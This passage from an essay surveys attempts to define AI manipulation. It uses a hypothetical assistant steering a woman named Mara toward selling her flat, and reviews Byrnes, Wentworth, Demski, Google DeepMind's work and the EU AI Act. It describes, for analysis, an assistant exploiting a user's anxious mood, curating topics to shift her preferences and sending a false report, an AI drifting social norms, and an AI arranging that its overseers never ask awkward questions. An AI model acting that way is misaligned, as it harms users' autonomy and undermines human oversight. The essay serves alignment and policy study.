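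Removing the incentive is therefore enough only if unintended influence is fairly harmless, a condition Farquhar and colleagues call *stability*. They compare a stable system to a puzzle box, which opens if you press the right spots but survives clumsy handling. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people already withstand influence from many sides, but they say stability is hard to prove. Stability fails, for example, if the articles a user finds most interesting also happen to radicalize him. An AI system designed only to interest him will then radicalize him, even though it gains nothing from the change.

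### Not caring what she decides

A more radical version would make the assistant indifferent to everything Mara ends up wanting or deciding. It would give her relevant information without using its prediction of her choice to decide the wording. In the comparison with 100 versions of her situation, the report that every owner received at the same hour meets this standard and the adapted messages don't. The rule forbids using the anxious evening and the remarks about her neighbours. It also forbids the false report if the sale was the only motive for it.

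Byrnes says this fits ordinary intuitions well, but he rejects it because he hopes advanced AI will discover surprising truths, especially about AI safety, and explain them to people who start out confused. He compares this AI to a disagreeable nerd who notices what we have misunderstood and keeps looking for a clearer way to explain it. To teach well, the AI has to care whether we understand, which means it is trying to influence our beliefs, and those are hard to separate from our desires.

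One of his readers proposed separating understanding from agreement. The AI would try hard to make sure people understood its evidence and arguments, but if they still rejected the conclusion, it would leave them alone. In Mara's case, the assistant's makers could reward it when she correctly answers questions about the repairs, whether or not she sells. They could measure this, and it would give the assistant no reason to frighten her, since frightened people probably learn worse.

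The weak point is the list of questions. If they are all about repairs and none is about the rising value of flats in her street, Mara will fully understand the case for selling but hardly know the case for staying. Someone with no interest in the sale would have to write the questions. Another reader suggested that an AI should influence people's beliefs only on questions they have asked it, and that it should do so without considering how they will act as a result. This would help with the choice of topics, but Mara can't ask about a danger she has never heard of.

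### Leaving the line to human judgement

We could also train the AI, without defining manipulation, to predict which conversations people would call good or bad. It would then avoid the bad ones, which would include most manipulation. The judges have to consider a conversation before it happens, because people who have been brainwashed are usually glad of it afterwards. They would object to the anxious evening even if they couldn't agree on why.

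Byrnes expects many people who work on language models to find this the obvious solution, but he worries that human judgement can itself shift. Suppose an AI has two goals: to give people as much pleasure as possible and to follow social norms. It might change the norms gradually, with each step acceptable by the standards of the time, until they permit whatever produces the most pleasure. This resembles Mara's 100 conversations, with a whole society in her place. Judges who never talk to the AI would slow the process down, but not if their friends and the journalists they read talk to it.

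Readers of the post discussed at length whether people could keep control just by giving orders. One reader imagined an AI that loves pink ponies but follows instructions, including an instruction to report anything its user might consider manipulative. It would report that it keeps making futures full of ponies sound attractive, and the user could tell it to stop. If the user hears this and doesn't mind, the reader thought, he is probably happy with ponies.

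Another reader replied that the AI could arrange things so that the person in charge never asks the awkward question, or so that somebody else is in charge when it comes up. The reader expected a clever system to find conversations that a user wouldn't object to at the time but would call manipulation if he saw them from outside. The other side answered that an AI that really wanted to obey wouldn't want to do this. So they disagreed mainly about whether training can make an AI want to obey, and a better definition of manipulation wouldn't settle that.

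### Byrnes's verdict and the replies

Byrnes concludes that manipulation, empowerment and corrigibility probably have no True Names, or at least none useful for alignment. He also considers making an AI that is good at engineering but bad at handling people, but doubts it would stay that way.

His verdict depends partly on the kind of AI he works on, which is brain-like. Some of the ideas he reviews do fail to separate advice from manipulation. A general penalty on large side effects, for example, penalizes both, because true advice can change a life as much as a lie can. But he rejects ideal reflection, and Harms's distinction between values and plans, largely because he doesn't know how to install such abstract goals in a brain-like AI. The methods he has in mind can give it only fairly simple goals, or ones closely tied to people's feelings. He repeatedly declines to say whether the same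 ideas would work for language models, which can at least follow rules written in ordinary English. His survey also leaves out path-specific objectives, although his objection to indifference partly applies to them.

Several of the people he discusses replied, including Wentworth, who argued that a True Name probably exists. A general intelligence solves large problems by handing smaller ones to parts of itself, and each part could do its own job better by taking over the others. A mind in which that kept happening would achieve very little, so any mind that works must have some way to keep its parts from manipulating each other. Wentworth admitted that his argument doesn't show what that way is.

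Byrnes answered with the example of someone hurrying to dry a wool sweater before going out. She doesn't put it in a hot dryer, because she still has in mind that she wants to look nice, so she needs no special rule between the parts of her mind. Wentworth replied that people often lose sight of their main goal. Even if he is right about minds, the parts of one mind ultimately serve the same goals, whereas Mara and the buyer want different things. A rule that prevents conflict between the parts of a mind might not protect Mara from the buyer.

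Jacob Cannell proposed in 2022 that AI should aim to empower people, which roughly means increasing their ability to control their future. Byrnes took him to be hoping that an AI would learn to avoid being manipulated and then extend this to humans. Cannell said that wasn't quite his view, and that empowering someone isn't the same as not manipulating her. An AI might find that manipulating people was the best way to improve their long-term prospects, and he thinks this trade-off arises in every approach to alignment, as it does for parents with children. He thus defends empowerment as a goal but largely concedes that it won't define manipulation.

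Abram Demski had suggested that we can recognize an agent when its results are easier to predict than its moves, as when a beginner can foresee that a chess grandmaster will win. Byrnes objected that a person brainwashed into loving paperclips would pass this test, because she could still pursue them with brilliant, unpredictable plans. In a reply that appears to be his, Demski considers how the person's opinions change instead of how she plans. He calls a change *legitimate*, roughly, if she would trust her later opinion now. Most people know that they would want more heroin if they tried it, but they don't take this as evidence that heroin is good for them. Similarly, Mara on the first day wouldn't defer to her opinions on the hundredth if she knew who had chosen the topics.

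The reply also sketches a way to train for this, in which a fast AI learns to predict where people's own slow, trustworthy deliberation would lead. Manipulating people would defeat the purpose, because it would spoil the deliberation the AI is meant to predict. Byrnes liked the word "legitimate" but thought it named a complicated mixture of wishes about how we learn, not a True Name. His objection seems fair, but a company could still use the idea to write examples for a language model.

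### Definitions that people can enforce

Rules for companies don't need a True Name, but someone has to be able to check whether a system has broken them. A definition can rest on the system's incentives, its intentions, how openly it acts, or the harm it does. Each has a different gap:

| What the definition checks | The report on the anxious evening | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive: does the system gain by changing her state of mind? | Yes, through her mood | Harm that is only a side effect |
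| Intention: does it act in order to change her? | Yes, if acting on an incentive is enough | Systems without intentions, if it isn't |
| Covertness: does it hide its goal or method? | Yes | Nagging and other open pressure |
| Harm: does she end up worse off? | Depends on the price and on what she wanted | Attempts that fail or turn out well |

Farquhar and colleagues combine the first two by treating influence as intentional when a system has an incentive to affect something and does affect it. This definition fits the simple program that settled on Tuesdays after nine. The program gains through Mara's anxiety, so it counts as intentionally exploiting her mood. An inspector could establish this without deciding whether the program has a mind.

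Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind define manipulation by its process. They use "persuasion" for any attempt to change beliefs or behaviour, and divide it into rational persuasion and manipulation. A rational persuader is open about their goals, offers facts and sound reasons, and succeeds only if these survive the listener's scrutiny. A manipulator bypasses or weakens the listener's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Akbulut and colleagues count deception as a special case of manipulation, and treat coercion separately, as forcibly restricting someone's choices. Their definition draws on Noggle's idea of a faulty mental state and on Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's work on hidden influence.

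On this view, manipulation always does *process harm*, because it fails to respect the person's own deliberation. It does *outcome harm* only if it works and the result is against her interests, a condition taken from Barnhill. The message sent on Mara's anxious evening does her process harm even if she ignores it.

According to Akbulut and colleagues, Article 5 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act bans subliminal influence and playing on people's vulnerabilities only if significant harm results or is likely. The Act uses two ideas that also appear in the philosophical accounts, bypassing reason and playing on a weakness, and adds a threshold of harm that most of those accounts lack. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI also defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes.

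The threshold makes Mara's case uncertain. If she sells on the anxious evening for much less than the flat is worth, the harm is easy to show. If the price is fair and she has lost only her neighbours, somebody must decide whether that loss is significant. After the 100 conversations she no longer cares much about her neighbours, so by her present standards she has hardly lost anything. A court would have to choose between her preferences before and after the conversations, because the word "harm" doesn't specify which ones count.

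A harm threshold is also hard to test before a system goes on sale, since researchers can't ethically cause serious harm to the people in their experiments. Akbulut and colleagues therefore kept the stakes small and counted manipulative tactics and the participants who changed their minds. Google DeepMind used these methods for the manipulation results it published with Gemini 3 Pro.

Both measures fall somewhat short of what a regulator needs. A count of changed minds includes people whom the model convinced with good arguments. Regulators who count tactics instead will miss influence that uses none of the tactics on their list, such as a true report given at a bad moment. The two measures can also disagree, since how often Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict its success in changing minds. A system could therefore pass a rule about methods and fail a rule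 about results, or the reverse. Mara's assistant might pass a test of its methods if the examiners read only its messages, because every sentence in them is true.
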